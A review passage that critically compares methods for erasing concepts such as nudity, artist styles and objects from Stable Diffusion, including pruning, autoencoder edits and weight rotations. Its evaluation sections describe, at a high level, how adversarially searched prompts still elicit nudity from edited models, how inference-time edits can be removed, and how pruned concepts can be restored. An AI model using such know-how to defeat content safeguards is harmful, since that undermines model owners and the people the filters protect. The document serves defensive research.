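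It is uncertain how much of this applies to Stable Diffusion, since Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what generalizes from their toy models to real networks. Superposition requires features that are rarely active together and a network that can function despite some interference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If that holds for image models, a minor painter's style is more likely than the general concept of a person to share neurons with something unrelated.

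### Evidence that concepts are separable

The best argument that concepts are separable is that pruning so few weights works. Chavhan and colleagues estimate that their masks cover about 0.12 percent of the model, and Yang and colleagues needed far fewer weights. Most of the weights that Deng and colleagues selected for ten objects were in only one mask. Reversing *ConceptPrune*'s rule removed the cat while keeping Van Gogh's style.

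Related styles also seem to depend on partly different weights. Chavhan and colleagues pruned Van Gogh's style and measured CLIP scores on prompts for four other painters. The table compares these scores with those measured after pruning each painter's own style. A lower score means less of the style remains.

| Painter | Own style pruned | Van Gogh's style pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 23.6 | 30.9 |
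| Picasso | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Da Vinci | 26.5 | 28.7 |
| Dali | 29.8 | 31.2 |

The gap is largest for Monet, whose style is close to Van Gogh's. If both styles used the same weights, pruning either style should have damaged Monet's by a similar amount. The paper doesn't give the unedited model's score for each painter, so we can't tell from the table how much pruning Van Gogh's style harmed the others.

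A small mask that removes a concept shows only that the model needs the masked weights to draw the concept from an ordinary prompt. Other weights could hold the rest of what the model has learned about the concept, because interrupting a long computation at one point can be enough to change its result.

### English springers and other dogs

In *ConceptPrune*, the clearest sign of overlap is that removing English springers also removed related dog breeds. Chavhan and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, but don't say which breeds disappeared or how often. Their main test couldn't have detected the problem, because Imagenette has no other dogs. After pruning, the classifier recognized springers in none of the images prompted for them, and recognized the correct class in 80.1 percent of the images prompted for the other nine classes. For the same reason, removing tench could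 have harmed other fish without affecting the scores.

This side effect can come from features that concepts have in common as well as from superposition. In the toy example, a fish and a church share a neuron although they have nothing in common. Springers and beagles both have fur and floppy ears, and learning these features separately for each breed would waste model capacity. A closer base prompt such as "a dog in a park" could help with this kind of sharing but not with superposition, because nobody would think to put a church in the base prompt for a fish.

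### Halving weights and rotating them

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, tested whether a concept depends on the size of a neuron's weights or on their direction (their proportions to one another). They changed the key and value matrices of cross-attention in three ways and prompted the model to generate a cat.

- Halving all the weights had almost no effect on the cat.
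- Rotating all the neurons in a layer together by a small amount clearly changed what the picture showed.
- Rotating each neuron independently badly damaged image quality.

The paper concludes that concepts depend mainly on the direction of the weights. Its evidence is sample pictures of one concept, and the size of the weights must matter at some point, since multiplying them by zero would cut the prompt off from the image. The paper also doesn't show what the shared rotation did to other concepts. Later layers were trained on inputs in the original orientation, so the rotation may also have changed dogs and churches.

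The result is compatible with pruning, because zeroing selected weights is different from shrinking all of them equally. Halving the weights (3, 1) gives (1.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction. Zeroing the second weight gives (3, 0), which turns the vector by about 18 degrees. Pruning therefore also changes directions, but only to the few that can be reached by setting weights to zero.

### Where memorized images are stored

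Stable Diffusion 1.4 has memorized some of its training images and reproduces them almost exactly when given their captions. One image is much narrower than a concept, so it should be easier to locate in the weights.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, reported that memorization of an image often depends on only a few neurons. They looked for neurons in the cross-attention value layers with unusual activity on a memorized caption, switched them off, and then switched them back on one at a time to find out which ones mattered. For images that the model copied exactly, the median number of neurons was four. Five or fewer were enough for two thirds of these images, and 28 captions depended on a single neuron. Switching off random neurons instead had no noticeable effect. But about a third of the captions that reproduce only the general composition of an image involved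 50 or more neurons.

Even captions that produce exact copies of training images shared neurons. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17 percent of these captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues also point out that the neurons they found only trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

In *Finding Dori*, a later paper from an overlapping team, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) argue that memorization isn't local. They optimized 100 different text vectors that all made the model produce the same memorized image. Then they ran two pruning methods on each vector, NeMo and a Wanda-based method that selects FFN-2 weights. If particular weights stored the image, each method should have selected nearly the same weights for all 100 vectors.

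The overlap between two selections was the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. For the Wanda-based method, it was below 0.6 in most layers and about as high for captions of different images as for vectors that produced the same image. NeMo's overlap exceeded 0.8 in all but the first layer, mainly because it selected few or no weights in those layers and two empty selections count as perfect agreement. NeMo also found nothing to prune in three of the seven layers, while the Wanda-based method selected weights in all seven. Some disagreement between the methods was inevitable because they search different kinds of layer.

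An overlap that hardly depends on the image suggests that many of the selected weights are general-purpose, like those Liao and colleagues found in cross-attention. But the test may exaggerate the differences for a single image. The optimized vectors started from random numbers and don't correspond to any sentence, so they may produce unusual activity in the network.

The two findings are compatible if a few neurons link a caption to an image and many other weights help generate that image. The same could be true of concepts, but Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing one image is a different task from removing a whole category, so their result isn't direct evidence about golf balls.

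### The "single neuron" method

If features don't line up with neurons, one option is to find the features first and edit those. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained for this purpose. Its encoder turns a vector $h$ from the model into a longer list of feature activities $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i w_i + b,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant.

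He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the ninth block of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It turns each vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 features, with 32 active at a time. They generated 100 pairs of concept and base prompts and kept the features that were active on the concept prompts and never on the base prompts. This filter is stricter than *ConceptPrune*'s, and is possible because most features are exactly zero on any given prompt. They ranked the remaining features by how often and how strongly they were active, and feature 2,755 came first for nudity.

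The "single neuron" of the title is this feature, which is a unit of the autoencoder, not of the image model. The method suppresses it by subtracting a multiple of its direction $w_i$ from the text vectors, which can change all 768 numbers in each, and leaves the U-Net unchanged. The paper is therefore evidence that one direction in the text encoder can control nudity, not that one neuron of the image model does.

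Suppressing the feature reduced the number of exposed body regions on the I2P prompts from 646 to 25, and suppressing the top 20 features reduced it to 17. Suppressing only the one feature lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 31.34 to 30.97. He and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly on I2P prompts, the same set they used for this test, so suppressing the feature may work less well on other prompts.

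The method needs a trained autoencoder and an extra step in every generation, and anyone who has the model can delete that step. It may be possible to build the edit into the weights instead. As the paper's formula is written, the subtracted vector comes from a list of words for the concept and doesn't depend on the user's prompt. If it is also the same for every token, an owner could subtract it once from the bias of the block's last layer. He and colleagues don't try this. A fixed vector also has a drawback, because the method subtracts it for every prompt, including unrelated ones such as a bowl of fruit.

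### OrthoEraser's projection

*OrthoEraser* starts from the claim that sensitive and harmless meanings share activation space, so removing one disturbs the other. It uses an autoencoder with 3,072 features. The paper doesn't name the network the autoencoder reads from, but the vector length of 768 and the attention between words match the text encoder.

The method first finds the sensitive features by comparing prompts. It then subtracts their contribution from $h$, runs the encoder again and notes which other features change the most. These are the "coupled" features, and the method protects them. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions that span the protected features, the edit is

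$$d = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sensitive}} z_i w_i, \qquad d^{*} = (I - QQ^{\top})\,d, \qquad \tilde h = h - \lambda d^{*}.$$

The projection removes from $d$ everything that lies along the protected directions, so subtracting $d^{*}$ can't change them.

The three-feature example shows the drawback of this. Suppose the fish is unwanted and the golf ball is protected. The fish direction is (−0.5, −0.87), and the projection leaves (0, −0.87). Subtracting that from a picture of a fish gives (−0.5, 0), which still contains a quarter of the fish signal. Subtracting a third more removes the fish completely, but the next layer then detects a church at half strength. Protecting the church as well would leave nothing to subtract, because the golf ball and the church already span both dimensions. The same limit applies to 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, so the method can protect only some of them. The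 method uses $\lambda = 3$, so it subtracts three times the corrected direction. Smaller values left some nudity, and larger ones visibly altered the rest of the picture.

In the reported results, *OrthoEraser* reduced the number of exposed body regions from 646 to 5. The CLIP score on ordinary captions was 31.33, compared with 31.34 for the unedited model. FID, measured against the unedited model's images instead of real photographs, was 1.15, so ordinary pictures barely changed.

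| Features suppressed | Exposed body regions | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Sensitive, without projection | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Coupled only | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
| Sensitive, with projection | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

Suppressing only the coupled features damaged ordinary pictures and left most of the nudity, so these features are worth protecting. It is less clear that the projection protects them. The row without projection has exactly the same three numbers as the top-20 version of the single-neuron method, which edits a different layer and subtracts a fixed vector from every prompt. In *OrthoEraser*, the size of the edit depends on how active the sensitive features are in the current prompt. When the prompt is for a bowl of fruit, there is almost nothing to subtract, with or without the projection, and this alone could account for much of the difference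 in FID.

The coupling is weak evidence that concepts share space in the model itself, because an autoencoder with four times as many features as dimensions can't make all the feature directions perpendicular. Subtracting some features will therefore always tend to shift others.

Like the single-neuron method, OrthoEraser leaves the weights unchanged, so it gives no protection once someone removes the extra code. Because its edit depends on the prompt, an owner couldn't build it into the model as a constant either.

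### Directions corrected for concepts to keep

CARE, from Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, needs no autoencoder. It edits the value vectors in cross-attention while the model generates an image. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the value vector $t$ of the target concept and removes the part of each prompt's vector $v$ that lies along $t$. But for Bruce Lee, $t$ also contains what all faces have in common. CARE corrects for this with a small set of concepts to keep, called anchors. If the rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ anchors, the corrected direction is

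$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t,$$

and the edit is

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \delta\,\frac{\langle d, v\rangle}{\langle d, d\rangle}\,d.$$

The gate $\delta$ is close to zero unless $v$ resembles the target. The matrix inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that are strong in the anchors, and $\gamma$ controls how much. With a very large $\gamma$, the anchors no longer matter and CARE becomes AdaVD.

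For example, suppose value vectors have two entries, one for faces in general and one for Bruce Lee in particular. The target is (1, 1), every anchor is (1, 0), and $\gamma$ is 0.2. The corrected direction is then (0.83, 5), which points mostly at the second entry. With the gate fully open, the results are:

| Value vector | After AdaVD | After CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.81, −0.14) |
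| Another person (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.97, −0.16) |

AdaVD removes Bruce Lee's face along with his identity and halves the face signal for everyone else. CARE keeps most of the face in both cases.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE lowered the CLIP score on prompts for Bruce Lee to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for AdaVD and 30.8 for the unedited model. It also changed images of Tom Cruise less than AdaVD did, with an FID of 5.9 compared with 13.1. When Upman and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, CARE did better than AdaVD on the target and on three of the four other painters. When they removed Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE removed Snoopy more thoroughly than AdaVD and did less damage to all four concepts meant to stay, but it removed Mickey less thoroughly, with a CLIP score of 22.6 compared with 19.9.

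In tests by Upman and colleagues, $\gamma$ behaves more like a switch than the continuous trade-off they describe between removing and preserving concepts. For Bruce Lee, the CLIP score was 30.0 at $\gamma = 0.1$, so CARE removed almost nothing, and 17.2 at $\gamma = 0.2$. The score hardly changed between $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$.

The choice of anchors matters too. When the anchors were closely related to the target, the score for Bruce Lee rose to 22.9, because protecting them also protected much of what identifies him. This is a problem when removing a concept like the springer, because the concepts that most need protection are other dogs.

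CARE adds less than one percent to AdaVD's generation time, but it too is an extra step that a user can delete. Without the gate, the edit would be a fixed matrix for each token position, and an owner could build a version shared by all positions into the value weights. That version would apply to every prompt, including those that didn't resemble the target.

### A permanent rotation

Orthogonal Concept Erasure does change the weights. Sun, Yu and colleagues replace each key or value matrix $W$ with $PW$, where $P$ is a rotation (or a reflection) that keeps the length of every neuron and the angles between neurons. For a single concept, they choose $P$ to minimize

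$$\|PWC_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|PWC_0 - WC_0\|^2.$$

$C_1$ contains the text vectors of the target, $C_*$ those of a replacement, and $C_0$ those of concepts to keep. A standard matrix decomposition gives the solution directly, without training. With many targets at once, matching each to its own replacement creates conflicts, so a modified first term acts on the whole space that the targets span.

They edited ten copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each to remove a different CIFAR-10 class. On average over the first five classes, CLIP still recognized the removed class in 4.6 percent of images, compared with 14.0 percent for UCE, and accuracy on the other nine classes was 98.7 percent. CIFAR-10 is a better test of similar concepts than Imagenette, although cats and dogs are easier to tell apart than two breeds of spaniel. With cats removed, accuracy on the remaining classes, which included dogs, deer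 and horses, still averaged 98.7 percent.

The method also removed 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. Afterward, a face detector recognized 3.4 percent of them, and recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 97.5 to 94.4 percent. The paper doesn't compare the method with *ConceptPrune* or Forget-It-All, so it is unclear whether a rotation spares related concepts better than zeroing weights in FFN-2.

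The method loses the small mask in exchange for this freedom. A rotation can change every weight in the matrices it edits, and a joint rotation for 100 people has no separate part for each of them. To restore one person, the owner must return to the original weights and compute a new rotation for the other 99, though that takes only seconds. Sun, Yu and colleagues also note that the replacement can be imprecise, leaving an image somewhere between the removed concept and its intended substitute.

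## Testing that the concept is gone

Researchers test whether a concept is gone with increasingly strict kinds of prompt. The mildest prompts name the concept, such as "a golf ball on the table". Others can produce it without naming it, like many of the I2P prompts used to test for nudity. The strictest are found by searching for prompts that make the edited model draw the concept again. Pruned models do well on ordinary prompts, but prompts found by search still produce nudity more than half the time.

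### Prompts that name an object

Deng and colleagues removed all ten Imagenette classes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at once, then prompted the model for each one. The table gives forgetting accuracy in percent and shows six of the ten classes separately.

| | Unedited | Forget-It-All | *ConceptPrune* | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 90.3 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Golf ball | 98.2 | 4.8 | 33.2 | 7.8 |
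| Gas pump | 94.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Church | 86.9 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 19.5 |
| Garbage truck | 89.1 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 28.9 |
| Chain saw | 78.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| English springer | 98.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Forget-It-All has the best average, though not the best result for every class. Much of *ConceptPrune*'s gap comes from golf balls. Without them, its average over the other nine classes is 4.5 percent. When Deng and colleagues removed only five classes, not including golf balls, the two pruning methods scored nearly the same, at 2.1 and 2.7 percent.

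The golf-ball result is odd because the classifier recognized no golf balls when Chavhan and colleagues removed that class alone. Removing ten classes also zeroes the weights in the nine other masks, which should make golf balls at least as hard to draw. Some of those extra weights may have been suppressing golf balls. A simpler explanation is that the two groups ran the method differently, since Chavhan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 for this test.

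Outside groups have had less success with *ConceptPrune*, even on single objects. Chavhan and colleagues report an average forgetting accuracy of 1.7 percent (lower is better), but Nguyen and colleagues measured 13.3 percent in their own comparison. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concept was gone in only 28 percent of images for churches and 26 percent for parachutes, according to their classifier, while the original paper's figures imply 94 and 93 percent. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues used different prompts and a different classifier, which may be stricter. But UCE scored 62 percent on both objects in the same test, so a stricter classifier can't fully explain the low scores.

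### Prompts that name an artist

Deng and colleagues removed five painters' styles at once, then prompted the model with 200 artwork titles per painter, each followed by the painter's name. They measured the CLIP score, where lower is better, and the success rate, which is the share of images with a lower CLIP score than the unedited model's image from the same seed.

| Method | CLIP score | Success rate (%) |
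|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.1 | – |
| Forget-It-All | 27.5 | 83.4 |
| *ConceptPrune* | 27.9 | 79.6 |
| MACE | 31.0 | 57.4 |
| UCE | 31.9 | 44.0 |

The success rate is a weak measure because it counts any drop in the score, however small. An edit that changed the pictures slightly without affecting the style would lower the score about half the time, so even a useless method should have a success rate near 50 percent.

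The two columns are also inconsistent. UCE lowered the average score by 10.2 points, but only 44 percent of its images scored lower than before. Those images' scores would have to drop by at least 23 points on average, while Forget-It-All's average drop was less than 15. The unedited model's 42.1, the same figure that Chavhan and colleagues give, was therefore probably measured on a different scale. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.5 for five styles in unedited SDXL. If the true starting score here was also in the low thirties, UCE removed almost nothing, which would explain its success rate, and Forget-It-All lowered the score by about four points instead of fifteen. The two pruning methods would still be well ahead of the others.

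### Prompts that imply the concept

The I2P prompts come from real users. Given these prompts, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images with 743 exposed body regions, compared with 148 after *ConceptPrune* and 32 after Forget-It-All.

These totals include armpits, bellies, feet and male chests. The narrower counts in this table, calculated from Deng and colleagues' per-region results, include only buttocks, female breasts and genitalia.

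| Method | All regions, version 1.4 | Narrow count, version 1.4 | All regions, version 1.5 | Narrow count, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 743 | 320 | 718 | 359 |
| Forget-It-All | 32 | 21 | 37 | 24 |
| MACE | 111 | 27 | 62 | 24 |
| *ConceptPrune* | 148 | 69 | 94 | 43 |
| UCE | 182 | 51 | 200 | 75 |
| ESD | 315 | 126 | 688 | 313 |

Forget-It-All's lead over MACE comes almost entirely from the least important regions. When those are left out of the count, the two are close on version 1.4 and equal on version 1.5. ConceptPrune does worse than UCE on version 1.4 and better on version 1.5.

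ESD removed more than half the exposed regions from version 1.4 but only 4 percent from version 1.5, although the two versions have the same architecture. In tests by Chavhan and colleagues, ESD reduced the number of images with nudity by 88 percent. A single test result is therefore a poor measure of how well ESD removes nudity.

A prompt can imply a removed object category by naming something that belongs to it. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that broad categories can return this way. After removal with SPM, which trains a small add-on module, a vision-language model still recognized the target 58 to 92 percent of the time. Neither pruning paper includes such a test. The golf-ball scores, for instance, come from prompts that name golf balls, so they don't show what the pruned model draws when asked for a putting green.

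### Searched prompts

Prompts found by search succeed in eliciting nudity 64.8 percent of the time against *ConceptPrune* and 61.7 percent against Forget-It-All. The next table gives success rates in percent, so lower is better. All the figures except Forget-It-All's come from Chavhan and colleagues.

| Method | Nudity | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck | Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.2 | 43.0 | 22.0 | 38.0 | 68.0 |
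| ESD | 76.1 | 54.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 60.0 |
| *ConceptPrune* | 64.8 | 34.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| Forget-It-All | 61.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Scissorhands | 22.3 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.1 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 11.3 | – | – | – | – |

The last three methods retrain the model. AdvUnlearn trains it on hostile prompts, so its resistance is expected, but the other two also resist far better than pruning on nudity. Pruning is better than UCE and ESD throughout, and for Van Gogh's style *ConceptPrune* is about as resistant as AdvUnlearn. A classifier's first guess was Van Gogh for 2.4 percent of searched prompts with *ConceptPrune* and 2.0 percent with AdvUnlearn.

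Both pruning papers describe their results too favorably. Chavhan and colleagues write that searched prompts have close to zero success on styles and objects, but this is true of only one of the four objects they tested, garbage trucks. Deng and colleagues conclude that Forget-It-All is the most robust method, but they compare it with only five others and leave out all three retrained methods in the table. Their success rates for those five are identical to those in the *ConceptPrune* paper, which also lists the missing methods.

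A method's resistance to searched prompts can differ greatly from its performance on ordinary ones. Selective Amnesia leaves 292 exposed regions on the I2P prompts, nine times as many as Forget-It-All, but searched prompts succeed far less often against Selective Amnesia than against Forget-It-All. Pruning might therefore suit a model owner who worries about accidental nudity better than one who expects determined users.

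A low success rate can also mean that the search was poor. In a second test by Chavhan and colleagues, the search never found an input that made the pruned model produce a recognizable parachute, although plain prompts did so 7 percent of the time.

Xiahou and colleagues tested five methods on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. *ConceptPrune* did best, with searched prompts producing nudity from the pruned model only 1.35 percent of the time. But the same prompts succeeded only 36.6 percent of the time on the unedited model, where ordinary prompts for nudity succeeded 88.4 percent of the time. They note that searched prompts transfer poorly from one model to another. The 1.35 percent is therefore no reason to doubt the 64.8 percent on Stable Diffusion.

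### Different papers, different scores

The two pruning papers report different results for how well *ConceptPrune* resists a set of prompts found by search and released by other researchers. Each score is the percentage by which a method reduces nudity on those prompts, so higher is better.

| Method | Score in the *ConceptPrune* paper | Score in the Forget-It-All paper |
|---|---|---|
| *ConceptPrune* | 85.2 | 59.8 |
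| UCE | 67.6 | 74.2 |
| ESD | 52.8 | 60.8 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Forget-It-All | – | 87.9 |

Forget-It-All leads *ConceptPrune* by 28 points if both scores come from the Forget-It-All paper, but by less than 3 if each score comes from the paper that introduced the method. Different settings for *ConceptPrune* could explain the discrepancy, which Deng and colleagues don't discuss. A generally harder test wouldn't explain it, because UCE and ESD scored higher in the later paper.

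Most of the older methods look much worse in the Forget-It-All paper than in earlier work because that paper tests a harder task. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, trained ten separate models and removed one Imagenette class from each. Chavhan and colleagues collected the single-class averages in this table, mostly from the original papers.

| Method | Forgetting accuracy, one class at a time (%) | Forgetting accuracy, ten classes at once (%) |
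|---|---|---|
| *ConceptPrune* | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| UCE | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 4.1 | 71.9 |
| ESD | 12.5 | 38.6 |

MACE is harder to judge. Its forgetting accuracy of 78.2 percent on ten objects looks suspiciously poor for a method designed to remove many concepts together. *MACE* (2024) has no comparable figure, because it tests objects one at a time, using CIFAR-10 classes and CLIP as the classifier. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* also finds that MACE does badly on ten Imagenette classes, with 64.3 percent on SDXL compared with 87.2 percent before editing. But that paper has the same first author as Forget-It-All, so its result isn't independent confirmation.

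For styles, MACE's success rate was 85.4 percent when Chavhan and colleagues removed one painter at a time and 57.4 percent when Deng and colleagues removed five. The larger number of painters may explain the lower rate, but nobody has run both tests with the same prompts. For nudity, nothing suggests that the comparison disadvantages MACE. The figure of 111 regions on version 1.4 comes from MACE's own paper, and Deng and colleagues measured a better result, 62, on version 1.5.

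Even two papers with the same first author report different results for using UCE to remove the ten Imagenette classes from SDXL. In the Forget-It-All paper, UCE leaves a forgetting accuracy of 12.6 percent and a usable model. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, forgetting accuracy is zero because the edited model collapses, with a CLIP score of 22.3 instead of 29.7. The Forget-It-All paper calls UCE the only earlier method with reliable support for SDXL, but the later paper runs eight earlier methods on SDXL.

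*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared benchmark because differences in data, metrics and settings make published scores hard to compare. The benchmark applies the same nine measurements to twelve removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it doesn't yet include *ConceptPrune* or Forget-It-All. Until someone tests both pruning methods under shared conditions, differences of a few points between their published scores mean little.

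### Gone, or harder to reach

If a search finds a prompt that produces a concept, the model can still draw it. Searches found such prompts for nudity in both pruned models, so neither has lost that concept. Garbage trucks may be gone from *ConceptPrune*'s model, where the search had a success rate of zero, but the search may have missed a prompt that works.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. They combined several tests on ten objects and three styles to tell the two apart. In one test, the unedited model does the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model does the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the removed concept.

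| Method | Plain prompts (%) | Searched inputs, higher of two tests (%) | Finishing a started picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

All three methods appear to remove the concept when tested with plain prompts. UCE mostly makes the model avoid the concept without erasing it. STEREO trains against prompts found by search and resists them well, but the edited model still completes one in five partly generated pictures of the object. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to get the concept wrong, comes closest to destroying it but badly damages other concepts. Finishing a picture is easier than starting one because much of the layout is already fixed after ten steps, so completing a picture doesn't show that the edited model could draw the object from scratch.

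Lu and colleagues didn't test pruning, and it is hard to predict how well it would do. Zeroing weights in FFN-2 changes the part of the network that generates the image, which should do more than block a word. But *ConceptPrune* selects weights based on their activity in the first ten steps, which the unedited model has already completed in this test.

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* applies a similar test to eight methods on SDXL, including some designed to resist searched prompts. It found that they all retained the removed concepts wherever an audit was possible. The paper's own method scores 0.82 on ten objects, compared with at most 0.26 for the others, where a higher score means more thorough removal. However, its training uses signals from this kind of audit, which gives it an advantage on the test. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) looks for plausible starting noise from which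 an edited model can still reproduce a picture of the removed concept. It found such noise for many methods and categories, and concludes that those methods hadn't truly erased the concepts.

The most direct evidence about pruning comes from a paper at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. The paper reports restoring much of what pruning had removed, and it recommends replacing pruned weights with noise instead of zeros.

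## Testing what else the model lost

Removing a concept can also damage abilities that the model's owner wanted to keep. Deng and colleagues and Chavhan and colleagues both conclude that pruning preserves general image generation. Their main evidence is an average over thousands of everyday captions. Researchers usually find more damage when they test individual concepts, especially ones close to the removed concept.

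### Everyday captions

Both groups generate images for 30,000 COCO captions and compute FID (lower is better) and the CLIP score (higher is better). This table uses the scores that Deng and colleagues report.

| Removed | Measure | Unedited | Forget-It-All | *ConceptPrune* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | FID | 14.04 | 14.02 | 14.11 |
| Nudity | CLIP score | 31.34 | 31.18 | 31.04 |
| Five styles | FID | 14.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
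| Five styles | CLIP score | 31.34 | 30.56 | 29.76 |
| Ten objects | CLIP score | 31.42 | 29.56 | 27.93 |

Removing nudity changed almost nothing. Removing five styles or ten objects, which takes more masks, did more damage.

FID can improve while the CLIP score gets worse. After MACE removed nudity, FID improved from 14.04 to 13.42, but the CLIP score fell to 29.41, the lowest of all the methods in that test.

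Neither measure is likely to reveal the loss of a few concepts. Suppose one caption in 1,000 mentions bagpipes, and the model forgets how to draw them, so the CLIP score on those captions falls by 12 points. The average over all captions falls by only 0.012. Deng and colleagues list the same unedited model at 31.42 in one table and 31.34 in another, a larger difference than losing six such concepts would cause. Losing a concept that never appears in the captions doesn't affect the CLIP score, and captions of everyday photographs rarely name a dog breed or a painter.

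The same arithmetic suggests that removing ten objects did some general damage. If each affected caption lost 12 points, about 15 percent of the captions would have to be affected to lower the average by 1.86. Captions about the ten objects, which include churches and golf balls, are surely much rarer than that, so many unrelated pictures must have become slightly worse.

The COCO score isn't a fully independent test of *ConceptPrune* either, because Chavhan and colleagues chose the sparsity partly by measuring CLIP scores on a subset of COCO prompts.

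### Five classes removed, five kept

A more direct test is to prompt the model for classes that the owner wants to keep. Deng and colleagues removed garbage trucks, cassette players, tench, English springers and chain saws, then prompted the model for the other five Imagenette classes. The table gives preserving accuracy in percent. The figures for the unedited model come from their separate ten-class test, because the five-class test doesn't include that model.

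| Kept class | Unedited | Forget-It-All | *ConceptPrune* | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 93.5 | 77.2 | 48.3 | 58.6 | 80.7 |
| Golf ball | 98.2 | 81.7 | 62.7 | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| Church | 86.9 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 75.0 | 66.8 |
| French horn | 98.4 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| Gas pump | 94.7 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| Average of the rows | 94.3 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

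The paper's averages for Forget-It-All (76.7), *ConceptPrune* (52.4) and UCE (71.9) don't match its rows, but the errors are small and don't change the order of the methods.

Forget-It-All's apparent loss of 18 points on the kept classes may not all be damage from the method. MACE scored only 78.2 percent on those classes although it had barely removed the others, with a forgetting accuracy of 58.5 percent. Forget-Me-Not is similar, at 76.9 and 48.9 percent. It would be odd for a method to damage parachutes and gas pumps this much while leaving most of its targets intact.

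The five-class and ten-class tests probably used different prompts or settings. With both MACE and Forget-Me-Not, all ten classes scored lower in the five-class test than in the ten-class test, and removing fewer classes shouldn't make every class harder to draw. For example, the classifier still recognized parachutes in 89.7 percent of images after Deng and colleagues used MACE to remove all ten classes, but in only 80.7 percent after they used it to remove five other classes and keep parachutes.

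The unedited model's score under the five-class setup is missing. If that score is close to 78 percent, Forget-It-All did almost no damage to the kept classes, but if it is 94.3 percent, the model lost about a fifth of the images it used to get right.

*ConceptPrune* did serious damage in either case, since it scored about 25 points below MACE in the same test. The damage was also uneven. The classifier recognized French horns almost as often as with MACE, but it recognized fewer than a quarter of the gas pumps. This is possibly because gas pumps share more features with garbage trucks and the other removed machines, but nobody has checked which masks caused the loss.

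*ConceptPrune* scores much higher in its own paper, where Chavhan and colleagues removed one object at a time. The other nine classes averaged 85.9 percent, compared with 80.2 for UCE and 66.9 for ESD. The lower score for removing five classes is consistent with this result, because joining five masks should do more damage than applying one.

Yet the 85.9 percent also comes without a score for the unedited model on the same test, and a score from another paper can't substitute for it. After *ConceptPrune* removed cassette players, for example, the other nine classes scored 94.3 percent, which is higher than the 92.9 percent that Deng and colleagues' unedited model averages on those classes. Nguyen and colleagues tested the edited and unedited models together, and *ConceptPrune* lowered the score on the kept classes by about 12 points.

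The single-object scores also vary within the *ConceptPrune* paper. After removing English springers, preserving accuracy is 80.1 percent in the main results and 93.7 percent in the comparison of layers. After removing parachutes, it is 80.6 percent in the main results and 72.8 percent in the layer comparison. The main results use Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the discrepancy might be due to a different version in the layer comparison.

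### What the overall score hides

Deng and colleagues rank the methods by their overall score, a harmonic mean of preserving and forgetting. For Forget-It-All, the class rows give

$$\frac{2 \times 0.764 \times 0.979}{0.764 + 0.979} = 0.858.$$

The next table repeats this calculation for six methods.

| Method | Forgetting accuracy (%) | Preserving accuracy (%) | Overall score, recalculated | Overall score in the paper |
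|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-It-All | 2.1 | 76.4 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| UCE | 5.5 | 72.9 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| SalUn | 15.3 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 77.5 |
| SPM | 37.0 | 76.8 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| *ConceptPrune* | 2.7 | 53.7 | 69.2 | 68.1 |
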